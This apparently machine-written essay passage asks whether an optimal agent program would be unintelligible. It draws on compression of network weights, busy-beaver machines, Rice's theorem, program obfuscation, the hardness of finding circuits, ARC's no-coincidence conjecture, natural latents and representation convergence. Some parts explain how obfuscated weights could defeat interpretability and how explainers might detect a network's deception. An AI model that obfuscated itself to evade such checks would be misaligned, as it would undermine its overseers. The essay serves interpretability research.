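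When the uncompressed model already fits in memory, decompressing weights can slow the model down for no benefit. *Huff-LLM* (2025) describes an earlier method that saved a third of the memory but made the model run 33 per cent slower. Compression is harder still during training, because the weights change at every step and the software has to compress them again each time. In *LCT* (2026), Zhu, Sun and colleagues cut the memory needed to train a small language model by 24.6 per cent, but each training step took 7.2 per cent longer.

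Their compressed format also keeps some redundancy for the sake of speed. It gives each batch of numbers a fixed amount of space so that a graphics processor can work on many batches at once. For bell-curve data, the part of each number that it compresses could in theory take 2.545 bits on average, but the format sets aside 3.

The hardware can impose patterns. Many processors reserve certain bits of each instruction for a code that identifies the operation, such as adding or copying. If a program uses addition far more than division, the code for addition will appear far more often in those positions. The program's designer can't change the instruction format, because it is part of the fixed hardware. The best program's instructions would therefore probably not look like random noise, although its stored data might. Spare memory may also contain a long run of zeros.

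### Noise that the right reader can understand

Even a program that looked like noise might be readable. In *The Physical Limits of Communication*, subtitled "Why any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from noise", Lachmann, Newman and Moore studied the most efficient way to send messages by light or radio.

Lachmann and colleagues start from Claude Shannon's result that a channel carries the most information when every possible message is equally likely. A stream of such messages looks completely random to someone who does not know the code. They then ask how much information a sender with limited energy can put into electromagnetic radiation. The formula for information is the same as the physicists' formula for entropy, so the most informative transmission has the same spectrum as the glow of a perfectly absorbing warm body. With a transmitter and receiver each one square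 metre in area and a metre apart, one joule per second could carry at most $1.61 \times 10^{21}$ bits per second. They call this a thought experiment, since they do not show how to build such a transmitter.

If any regularity distinguished the message from noise, the sender could have encoded it more efficiently. But the message looks like noise only to a receiver who does not know the format, so the intended receiver can still read all of it.

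The same is true of a compressed encyclopedia. It looks random because of its format, whether or not its articles are clear.

The comparison with a compressed encyclopedia is imperfect because the encyclopedia has a readable original, while the best program might come out of a blind search and have none. Anyone with the processor's manual could still work out what each instruction does, but no manual would explain what the stored numbers mean. Unpacking them might reveal something as clear as an encyclopedia article or something that nobody understands.

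Removing redundancy can even make things easier to understand. Chaitin treats a scientific theory as a program that calculates data, and says a theory has value only to the extent that it is shorter than the data. Newton's laws, together with the planets' positions and speeds on one date, can replace long tables of where the planets will be. The laws contain far less repetition than the tables and explain the planets' movements much better.

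### How random are the weights of trained networks?

Trained networks are the most capable programs available, though they may not be the best programs for their hardware. Researchers have measured how random their weights look, mostly for weights stored in a 16-bit number format called BF16. One bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent (the number's rough size, as a power of two), and seven give the fraction, which fixes the value more precisely.

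Zhang and colleagues found that the signs and fractions are close to random, but the exponents carry only about 2.6 bits of information out of 8. Only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occur. *ZipServ* (2026) reports similar figures for models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, in which the three most common exponents cover more than 67 per cent of the weights. In theory, each weight could take about 10.6 bits to store, so roughly a third of the file is redundant.

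That seems to show that the weights are not noise. But Zhu and colleagues made the same calculation for numbers drawn at random from a bell curve, and the results were almost the same:

| Part of the number | Bits in BF16 | Information in trained weights | Information in random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 8 | 2.6 to 2.7 bits | 2.5 bits |
| Sign and fraction | 8 | nearly 8 bits | 7.9 bits |
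| Whole number | 16 | about 10.6 bits | 10.5 bits |

Pure noise stored in this format would therefore shrink about as much as a trained network does. Most of the redundancy comes from the format, which can represent a much wider range of sizes than the weights use. Huff-LLM reports savings of 17 to 33 per cent for two 16-bit formats, with the larger savings in BF16 because it has more exponent bits.

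These measurements treat each weight separately, so shuffling all the weights would not change the results, even though it would destroy the network. Similarly, counting the letters in a book shows that "e" is common but not that the letters form words. The weights look like noise one at a time, but there may be patterns across many weights that this kind of test cannot detect.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information a network can store. They trained small language models on random sequences of 64 tokens. Each token was one of 2,048 possibilities and so carried 11 bits, for a total of 704 bits per sequence. Since the sequences had no patterns to learn, a model could predict them better than chance only by memorising them. If a trained model's predictions reduced the number of bits needed to record a sequence from 704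 to 4, the model had stored 700 bits about that sequence.

Morris and colleagues increased the amount of training data until the total number of bits stored in the models stopped rising. Models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the additional memory stored no recoverable data.

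The number of bits a network can store per parameter depends on the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises earlier estimates as 2 to 4 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 bits when networks memorised random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2.00 bits in an adapter, a small set of extra weights engineers train on top of a finished model. Such measurements are lower bounds, because training may not find the most efficient way to store data. A network uses its weights to process information as well as to store it.

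Still, a typical weight has 10.6 random-looking bits, while networks have been able to store only 4 bits or fewer per weight. Much of the apparent noise is probably left over from the random numbers that training starts with and the random order in which it uses the data. Morris and colleagues note that engineers can reduce models to fewer than 2 bits per parameter and keep much of their usefulness, which also suggests that many of the bits aren't needed. But the discarded bits matter somewhat. Zhang and colleagues cite a test in which rounding a small reasoning model's weights and intermediate results to 8 bits lowered its average score from 48.8 to 44.3 per cent.

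If the argument from wasted memory is right, the best program needs every one of its bits. Trained networks look random for a different reason, since many of their bits seem to do very little. The noisy appearance of today's weights is therefore not evidence that the best program would look like noise. The unused capacity does not refute Wyeth, though, because it suggests that a better program would fit in the same memory.

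## Can a program be too hard to analyse even when it is short?

The Collatz rule halves a positive whole number if it is even, and multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd. Applying the rule repeatedly, starting from 7, gives 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. A program that repeats the rule until it reaches 1 needs only a few lines of simple arithmetic. It eventually stops for every starting number anyone has tried, but nobody has proved that it always does. If the best agent for a machine relied on steps like these, its code could be short and orderly but still too hard to analyse.

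### Small machines that resist analysis

Such puzzles turn up in very small Turing machines. A Turing machine moves along an endless tape of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1, and is always in one of a few states. For each state and each symbol the machine might read, a table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. A five-state machine's table has only ten entries.

In 1962 Tibor Radó asked for the largest number of steps an $n$-state machine can take before stopping, if it starts on a tape of zeros and eventually stops. This number, $S(n)$, is the busy beaver value. No program can calculate it for every $n$. If one could, we could find out whether a machine ever stops by running it for $S(n)$ steps, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this.

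*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports the proof that $S(5)$ is 47,176,870. In 1989, two researchers had found a five-state machine that runs for that many steps before stopping. The proof had to show that every other five-state machine either stops by then or never stops. An online group, most of them without academic posts, spent two years on this, and one member released a complete proof in the spring of 2024. Coq, a program that checks proofs, verified the whole proof. The group narrowed about 16.7 trillion possible tables down to 181,385,789 machines, and general methods settled all but 13 of them.

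Each of the 13 needed its own proof. One, Skelet #1, goes into a repeating loop, but only after more than $5.4 \times 10^{51}$ steps. A supercomputer simulating $10^{18}$ steps per second would take over $10^{26}$ years to reach the loop. Nobody could classify another, Skelet #17, until Xu (2024) proved in *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* that it never stops. The Coq version of that proof is almost 7,000 lines long, for a machine with a ten-entry table. Blanchard and colleagues describe Skelet #17 as an obfuscated Gray code, a way of counting that changes only one digit at a time. Nobody designed the obfuscation; the machine turned up in a search by Georgi Georgiev, known as Skelet, whose 2003 program went through the five-state tables and left 43 machines unsolved by his count.

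About 1,214 of the roughly 33 billion six-state machines were still unsolved when the paper was written. One of them, Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 1.5, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, 303 and so on. The machine stops if the odd numbers in the list ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. About half the numbers should be odd, and a probability estimate puts the chance of the machine ever stopping below 1 in $10^{224{,}000{,}000}$. But nobody can prove that it won't stop, and its resemblance to the Collatz problem suggests that a proof would be very difficult.

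Skelet #17 was hard to analyse because it was difficult to work out what it was doing. Researchers know exactly what Antihydra does and can explain it in a few sentences, but they don't know whether it ever halts. A program's mechanism can therefore be intelligible even if some questions about its behaviour have no known answer.

Standard mathematics cannot determine whether some machines ever stop. One machine with 748 states searches for a contradiction in ZF, a set of axioms used as a foundation for mathematics, and stops if it finds one. Its table would fit into about 2 kilobytes. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but they cannot prove this, because Gödel showed that such axioms cannot prove their own consistency. Legg's theorem places a similar limit on proofs about powerful predictors.

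### Rice's theorem and finite machines

In 1953 Henry Rice published a proof that extends Turing's result to other questions about behaviour. No general method can determine which programs have a given property of the outputs they produce for their inputs, unless all programs have that property or none do.

Suppose someone had a tool that could tell whether any given program ever prints "yes". To find out whether a program $P$ stops, they could write a second program that runs $P$ silently and then prints "yes". The second program prints "yes" only if $P$ stops, so the tool would solve the problem Turing proved unsolvable.

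Rice's theorem rules out a single method of analysis that works for every program. People can still analyse particular programs, and programmers can use only construction methods that keep the analysis easy. The theorem applies equally to readable and tangled programs, so it gives no reason to expect the best program to be harder to analyse than others.

The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A machine with $b$ bits of memory (counting everything that affects its next step) has at most $2^b$ states. If it runs on its own for more than $2^b$ steps, it must have repeated a state, and it will cycle forever. Running it for that long therefore shows whether it stops. Antihydra's numbers would fill an 8-megabyte memory after about 115 million multiplications, so the question that mathematicians can't answer would not arise on that computer.

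Any precise question about a program's behaviour on fixed hardware has an answer that some procedure can find, although the procedure may take too long. A machine with 16 bits of memory has only 65,536 states to check, but one with 300 bits has about $2 \times 10^{90}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If the machine receives signals, the analyst has to consider every possible signal in every state, but the number of cases is still finite.

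Even a program that finishes in a fraction of a second can be too hard to check. Suppose two circuits each take 100 on-or-off inputs, and an engineer wants to know whether they always give the same output. Trying all $2^{100}$ combinations at a rate of $10^{18}$ per second would take about 40,000 years. If someone found an input on which the circuits differ, it would be easy to confirm, but nobody knows a method of ruling out such inputs that is fast for every pair of circuits. *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* (2013) covers the special case of circuits that can also run backwards. The term "coNP-complete" in the title means that a fast general method for that case would also give fast methods for a large family of other problems, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

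### Programs rewritten to hide their workings

A programmer can also deliberately rewrite a program so that it behaves as before but is hard to analyse, which is called program obfuscation. Simple methods, such as renaming variables and adding useless steps, only slow a reader down. Cryptographers want a method that is as hard to undo as a strong cipher is to break.

In 2001 cryptographers proved that no method can take every program and hide everything about it except its behaviour. A weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, looks achievable. Suppose two programs of the same length always give the same outputs for the same inputs, but one is orderly and the other is a mess. After one of them is obfuscated, nobody with a realistic amount of computing power can tell which one it was. Anyone who could recover the orderly design from the result would be able to tell, so recovering it must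 also be infeasible.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a non-profit that studies the theory of making AI safe. Its post *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. The post concludes that if someone could obfuscate a neural network's weights in this way, standard analysis of the network's internal mechanisms would be hopeless in the worst case.

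Selection for performance is unlikely to turn a readable program into an obfuscated one. The obfuscated version makes the same choices as the original, so it cannot score higher unless it is faster. Known obfuscation methods make programs vastly larger and slower, which would lower the score on most fixed machines. If a machine had enough spare capacity to run the obfuscated version just as well, the two would tie and an engineer could use the original. This argument assumes that a readable original exists, but the best program could be hard to analyse from the start, as Skelet #17 was.

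Obfuscation could also help an agent if others can read its code. A poker program would do better if opponents who inspected it could not work out when it bluffs. This kind of secrecy does not raise an agent's Legg–Hutter intelligence, because the environments in that measure receive only the agent's actions. It could raise the agent's score in Orseau and Ring's version, where the environment runs the agent's code.

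Some tasks require programs that are hard to analyse, even when nobody wants to hide the design. A typical password checker scrambles whatever the user types and compares the result with a stored one. Anyone can read the scrambling procedure, but nobody can feasibly work out a well-chosen password from the code. A good agent might contain many such components, and a person could understand how each one works without being able to predict which inputs would trigger it.

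The Alignment Research Center post suggests that researchers might get around obfuscated weights by watching a network during training and recording each new piece of structure as it appears, so they wouldn't have to recover it from the finished network. The post describes many of its ideas as half-baked and says that researchers don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

### The difficulty of finding circuits

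In mechanistic interpretability, a circuit is a part of a network that accounts for some behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, calculated how hard it is to find circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network found in most language models.

In one version of the problem, a researcher is given a network, a single input and a size limit, and looks for a set of neurons within that limit that gives the same output as the whole network when the other neurons are removed. A network of 1,000 neurons contains about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ sets of ten. Testing them all at a billion sets per second would take more than 8 million years.

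Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding such a circuit is NP-complete. A proposed circuit is quick to check, but a method that quickly found one in every network, without testing every candidate, would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which computer scientists have sought fast methods for decades. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit may take too long. The problem remains hard in networks with few layers, and under standard assumptions no fast method can guarantee even a circuit close to the smallest possible size.

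These results concern worst cases. The proofs translate problems known to be hard into questions about networks, and the resulting networks may look nothing like the ones engineers train. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have structure that makes circuits easier to find, but they think the experiments so far suggest otherwise.

Some easier problems are still useful to solve. For example, a researcher can quickly find a circuit that reproduces the network's output for one input, together with one neuron that the circuit cannot do without. One way is to remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. This must happen at some point, because the whole network gives the right output and an empty one does not. The neurons left just before the change form a working circuit, and the neuron whose removal caused the change is one it needs. For 1,000 neurons, this takes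 at most 1,000 tests.

The resulting circuit may contain hundreds of unnecessary neurons and may fail on other inputs. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a popular automated method, which also removes components one at a time, produces interesting results because it is well suited to this easier problem. That would also explain why circuits found this way sometimes pass the researchers' tests and then fail elsewhere.

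A researcher may not need the smallest circuit to understand a network, just as a mechanic can understand an engine without knowing whether a simpler one would do the same job. The difficulty of finding the smallest circuit is therefore weak evidence that a network is unintelligible. It is also hard to check a circuit on every input, and this is a more serious problem because an explanation that holds only on the tested inputs could miss the behaviour that matters most.

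### Wolfram's wall of found stones

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Stephen Wolfram gives a reason to expect that trained systems have no simple explanation. He used grids in which each cell follows one of two simple rules to set its colour from those of nearby cells. A pattern begins with one coloured cell, develops row by row, and may die out. To find a pattern that lasts exactly 50 steps, his program changed the rule for one random cell at a time and kept only the changes that didn't make the result worse.

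The program reached 50 easily. Repeated runs led to different solutions, most of which had no mechanism that Wolfram could identify. They seemed to "happen to work". When he used similar grids to learn a mathematical function, which took 50,000 random changes in one case, the results looked just as complicated.

Wolfram explains this by computational irreducibility, his term for processes whose outcome can be found only by running them or doing an equivalent amount of work. In his view, even simple programs can behave in so many complicated ways that a search is likely to find some behaviour that fits the goal. He compares the result to a wall built from stones that were lying around, where the only explanation for the pattern is that those stones were available. He concludes that making machine learning understandable would mean giving up irreducible processes and, with them, much of its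 power.

This is close to Wyeth's claim, but one of Wolfram's own examples counts against it. In the 50-step task, he could construct a simple solution by putting a single cell with the second rule in the right place. This solution was understandable and met the goal just as well, but the search did not favour it, and random changes normally missed it. The complexity came from the search method, which may also be true of neural networks.

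Wolfram also infers irreducibility largely from how complicated the pictures look, but Skelet #17 looked patternless to many people before someone found its hidden counting system. He accepts that every irreducible system contains "pockets" of reducible behaviour that people can describe with simple laws, though he doubts that they will always cover what people want to know.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

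The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from the opposite intuition, proposed by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If the digit 3 made up 11 per cent of the digits of π instead of 10 per cent, for example, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation.

To make this precise, the post considers reversible circuits that turn $3n$ bits into $3n$ bits. Some inputs end in $n$ zeros. The surprising property is that none of them produces an output that also ends in $n$ zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ such inputs, and if the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would have a chance of about $2^{-n}$ of producing such an output. The chance that none of them does is roughly

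$$(1 - 2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}$$

With $n = 10$, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and about a thousand of them should produce outputs that also end in ten zeros. The chance that none do is around 1 in $10^{445}$. Some circuits still have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit always turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones.

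According to the conjecture, every circuit with the property has some such reason, and a computer can check it quickly. The checker is a fast program that takes a circuit and a fairly short string of advice. For every circuit with the property, some advice makes the checker accept, while for 99 per cent of random circuits, none does. If the checker had to be right about every circuit, the conjecture would imply that every circuit without exceptions of this kind has a short proof that it has none, which most computer scientists doubt. Allowing the checker to wrongly accept a few circuits makes the conjecture more plausible.

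If the conjecture is true, the advice exists and is quick to check, but finding it could take unreasonably long. This is another reason the Alignment Research Center wants to gather explanations while a network is being trained.

Its researchers want to apply the same idea to neural networks. A trained network predicts its training data far better than a network with random weights, and they believe something in its internal structure must explain this. Wolfram's 50-step patterns are a weaker test, because a search that tries many grids can find one with a particular lifetime partly by luck. Luck is much less likely to explain how a language model predicts billions of words well.

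The blogger awestover argues against the conjecture in *refuting NCP*, expecting the principle to hold for many "squishy" (roughly, compressible) systems but not in general. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, with an extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. If the assumption holds, disproving any of those versions would disprove the original.

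A former researcher at the organisation raised a practical objection in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. An automated explainer has limited capacity, and would have to use some of it to explain any deception by the network, even if the deception had no effect on the network's performance, while ignoring countless other details that also had no effect. He did not see how to make the explainer select the right details. The organisation replied in 2026 that its plan no longer requires this choice, because it now aims to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system. For a network with a trillion parameters, it hopes for an explanation with roughly a trillion parameters.

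No person could understand an explanation of that size. The Alignment Research Center intends it for other programs rather than people. These programs would use it to estimate how often the network will fail or to detect when it is behaving abnormally. The center's researchers chose this goal mainly because they think it is unsafe to assume that people will be able to understand the structures that matter for safety.

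## Would the best agent contain structure and concepts that people recognise?

The strongest case against Wyeth starts from the fact that real machines have limited memory. In principle, an agent program could be a list of the best action for every possible history. Such a list would contain no concepts, but it would outgrow any real machine's memory within a few turns. A program with limited memory has to exploit regularities in its surroundings, and people have learned to exploit many of the same ones.

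### Why a table of responses does not fit

Suppose that on every turn the 8-megabyte computer receives one byte, which can take 256 values, and answers yes or no. A table of answers needs one bit for every sequence of bytes it might receive. The first three turns take about 17 million bits, or a quarter of the memory. The fourth turn alone would take 4.3 billion bits, which is 64 times the memory, and by the tenth turn there are more than $10^{24}$ sequences. In a longer game, the program must therefore treat vast numbers of sequences alike, and it will do well only if the sequences it groups together have the same best answer.

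Arithmetic is similar. A table of the products of all pairs of 32-bit numbers would take about 150 million terabytes, while a long multiplication routine takes less than one kilobyte. Any small program that gets every product right must use some general property of multiplication.

The best agent might use a property that people have missed. In 1960 Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method of multiplying large numbers could be much faster than the one taught in schools. Within about a week, a student named Anatoly Karatsuba had found one. For two-digit numbers, it replaces four small multiplications with three. To work out 23 × 47, it multiplies the tens digits (2 × 4 = 8), the units digits (3 × 7 = 21), and the sums of the digits (5 × 11 = 55). Subtracting the first two results from the third leaves 26, which is the number of tens, so the answer is 800 + 260 + 21 = 1,081. People lacked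 this idea until 1960, but anyone who knows school algebra can follow it. A program built on unfamiliar concepts may therefore be unintelligible only until somebody works the concepts out.

### A world model that behaviour reveals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that a sufficiently competent agent must have learned a model of how its environment works. This world model is a set of estimates of the probability that each action, taken in each state, leads to each possible next state.

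The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can always see the current state, the probabilities of moving between states under each action never change, and some series of actions leads from any state to any other. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between two such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best chance that any agent could have. The agent must also be deterministic, always taking the same action given the same goal and history. The theorem makes no assumptions about the agent's design or training.

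The proof works by giving the agent choices. Suppose that pressing a switch turns on a light 70 per cent of the time. The agent can either press it 100 times and get the light at most 50 times, or press it 100 times and get the light more than 50 times. A competent agent chooses the second goal, and its first action reveals the choice. If the questioner keeps raising the number 50, the agent changes its choice at around 70, which gives an estimate of the probability. In general, the error in the estimate is at most

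$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $P$ is the true probability and $\hat{P}$ is the estimate. If $P$ is 0.7, $\delta$ is 0.1 and the agent can handle goals with 101 steps, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the truth. With 10,001 steps, it is within 0.007. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one reveals the probability to within about 0.02 at that length.

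For an event with a probability of 0.001, however, the permitted error at 101 steps is almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself. A competent agent can therefore be badly wrong about rare events. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not have a world model that anyone could recover.

In an experiment, agents were trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions. The average error of the recovered model still shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general agents, agents that act partly at random, and environments that the agent can only partly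 see.

Richens and colleagues contrast their result with the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often cite as proof that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. They point out that the "model" in that theorem can be a policy that takes the same action in every state.

The 2025 theorem is much stronger, but it concerns policies, not the programs that Wyeth's claim is about. The world model is recovered only from the agent's choices, so a tidy program and a tangled one with the same policy yield the same model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not show how an agent uses its model, or whether the agent uses it to plan.

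The questioner also supplies the list of states. Someone who asks about lights and switches will get a model of lights and switches, even if the agent divides up the world differently. Such a model would help an engineer find out what an unreadable agent had learned, but it would not reveal the agent's own concepts. The method is practical only for small environments. The experiment involved 2,000 probabilities, but a world described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about $10^{30}$ states.

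### When one agent's concepts translate into another's

A litre of air contains more than $10^{22}$ molecules, but someone across the room can predict almost everything about its effect on them from its temperature and pressure alone. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) proposed that, for most of the physical world, the information that matters at a distance is likewise much simpler than the system it comes from, and that these simple summaries are the concepts people use. If so, many kinds of mind, including AI systems, should arrive at roughly the same concepts.

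A commenter under *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* distinguished two versions of the hypothesis. The first is that human concepts are useful, so other minds have a reason to learn them. The stronger version is that they are the only good concepts, which leaves other minds little choice but to learn them. The commenter accepted the first version but doubted the second, because rival schools of scientists often describe the same thing in different terms.

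In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) worked out when one agent can be sure that another shares one of its concepts. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each explains the connection between the parts by a hidden quantity, or latent, but their latents may differ. For example, $X_1$ and $X_2$ could be the first 500 and the next 500 rolls of a loaded die, and Alice's latent could be the die's bias.

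A latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda), \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$$

The first condition, mediation, requires the latent to account for the whole connection between the two parts. Someone who knows the die's bias learns nothing about the second 500 rolls from the first 500. The second condition, redundancy, requires either part alone to be enough to work out the latent ($H$ measures the remaining uncertainty). The die meets this condition approximately, since either half of the rolls gives a good estimate of the bias.

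Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' latents satisfy mediation. They prove that if Alice's latent is also redundant, then any latent Bob uses determines it. This is because each half of the data carries the information in Alice's latent, and Bob's latent must account for everything the halves have in common. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other kind of latent has this guarantee.

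If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the guarantee. In the worked example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The two results usually agree, and knowing the second leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first. It follows that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often, compared with 1 bit for a pure guess.

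Natural latents do not always exist. For example, a father's height and his son's are related, but neither height alone is enough to determine a shared quantity that explains the relationship. The theorem also requires the two agents to make the same predictions about the parts in question. Wyeth's ideal agent may predict some things much better than people do, and the theorem does not apply to those.

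Even when the guarantee holds, Bob's version may be unreadable. He could memorise the first 500 rolls, which would count as a latent that satisfies mediation. His memory would then determine the bias, but only as a pattern spread across 500 numbers. It would still determine the bias mathematically if he stored the rolls in a code that nobody could feasibly break. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited capacity to use natural latents directly, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that satisfies mediation. This is a good reason to expect familiar concepts on fixed hardware, although they describe it as an intuition and have not proved it.

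### Does modularity make a better agent?

A program can contain familiar concepts and still be hard to read if every part affects every other. In 1962 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon argued that complex systems are usually nearly decomposable, meaning that they consist of parts that are strongly connected inside but only weakly connected to each other.

Simon imagined two watchmakers whose watches each have 1,000 parts. One builds each watch as a single unit, and an unfinished watch falls apart if he puts it down to answer the telephone. The other builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so an interruption undoes only the unit he is working on. If the telephone has a 1 per cent chance of ringing each time they add a part, the first watchmaker needs an average of about 2.3 million steps to finish a watch and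 the second needs about 1,200.

The story explains why people and evolution produce modular things, but the few watches the first man finishes keep time just as well. The best program for a machine is the one that scores highest, even if no search would ever find it. Simon also recognised that complex systems without modular structure might exist and largely escape people's notice and understanding.

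In related experiments reported in 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon simulated the evolution of logic circuits with four inputs. One task was to detect whether both the first two inputs and the last two differed from each other, and the other was to detect whether either pair differed. When the task kept switching between these two, the circuits evolved a separate part for each pair, but when it stayed the same, evolution usually produced tangled circuits that performed it just as well. Having separate parts helped the circuits adapt to a new task, but an agent that already has the best fixed program for its environments does not need to evolve.

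In 2013 Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson found that penalising connections also caused modular networks to evolve. These networks performed better and adapted faster to new tasks than networks evolved without the penalty. Real hardware also penalises connections, because moving data around a chip takes time. This is a reason to expect the best program to be modular, however it is found.

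However, a shortage of components favours designs that use the same parts for different calculations, which can make them harder to understand. Suppose a chip has to calculate whether two inputs are both on, and also whether they differ, using only NAND gates (a standard component that outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1). Separate circuits would need two gates for the first calculation and four for the second. But both circuits start with the same gate, so a combined circuit needs only five gates in total, and a five-gate chip has room only for that design. A person can still follow this circuit, but neural networks share components on a much larger scale through superposition, where the same neurons help represent many different features.

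The strongest reason to expect the best program to be modular is that, if the world consists of nearly separate parts, a program with limited memory benefits from modelling them separately. Suppose an agent has to predict 20 switches that turn on and off independently. A single table of the probabilities of going from every combination of switches to every other has more than a trillion entries. Separate tables for each switch have four entries each, or 80 in total.

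But the parts of the real world are seldom completely separate. If one switch slightly affects another, an engineer might leave out the connection to keep the program simple. The highest-scoring program would include it, along with weaker and weaker connections, as far as the machine's memory and time allowed. So it could have a clear modular structure with an enormous number of small exceptions.

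### Do trained networks arrive at the same concepts?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that AI models become more alike inside as they improve, because they are all approaching the same statistical picture of reality. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), they tested this by checking whether different models place the same items close together. For example, a researcher can give 1,000 photographs to an image model and their captions to a language model, then compare each item's ten nearest neighbours in the two models. If the models had nothing in common, about 1 per cent of the neighbours would match by chance.

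Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, challenged the evidence by showing that similarity scores can rise just because models are larger or because researchers compare many layers and report the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the data to measure how high the scores would go by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), after this correction, measures of overall similarity mostly stopped rising with model size. Larger models still agreed more about which items were neighbours, but not more about how far apart those neighbours were.

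Researchers still disagree about whether models are converging. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that Gröger and colleagues' correction for the choice of layer could itself have removed the overall trend, so models may be converging on a global scale after all. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models are converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) casts more doubt on convergence, suggesting that some of the apparent agreement may come from accidental correlations.

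Even if the convergence is real, the models may have picked up human ways of dividing up the world from their training data, since most of them learned from photographs, text and code that people made. A system that learned from raw radio signals might divide it up differently. Two networks could also share a concept that no person has, so agreement between models doesn't show that they agree with people.

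The evidence also comes mostly from models that interpret images or text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly explored whether the hypothesis holds for models that predict the effects of actions, the kind closest to what an agent needs.

### Words inside a language model

More direct evidence about human concepts came in July 2026, when researchers at the AI company Anthropic looked for them inside its Claude language models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) borrows the idea of a global workspace from neuroscience. According to that theory, the brain does most of its work in specialised systems, but makes a small amount of information available to all of them at once, which people can report and reason with.

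A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers called an activation. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change to the activation at one layer affects the final layer, on average:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last layer's activation at the same position or a later one. The average is over a thousand texts. For each token in the model's vocabulary, they used $J_\ell$ to calculate a pattern that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. They could then describe any activation by listing the tokens whose patterns were strongest in it.

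Researchers gave a language model the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The pattern for "spider" appeared in the model's middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that required an unspoken intermediate step, replacing the pattern for that step produced the answer that matched the replacement 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

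The same pattern can serve many purposes. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. In a wider test with countries, months, animals and numbers, such replacements worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength.

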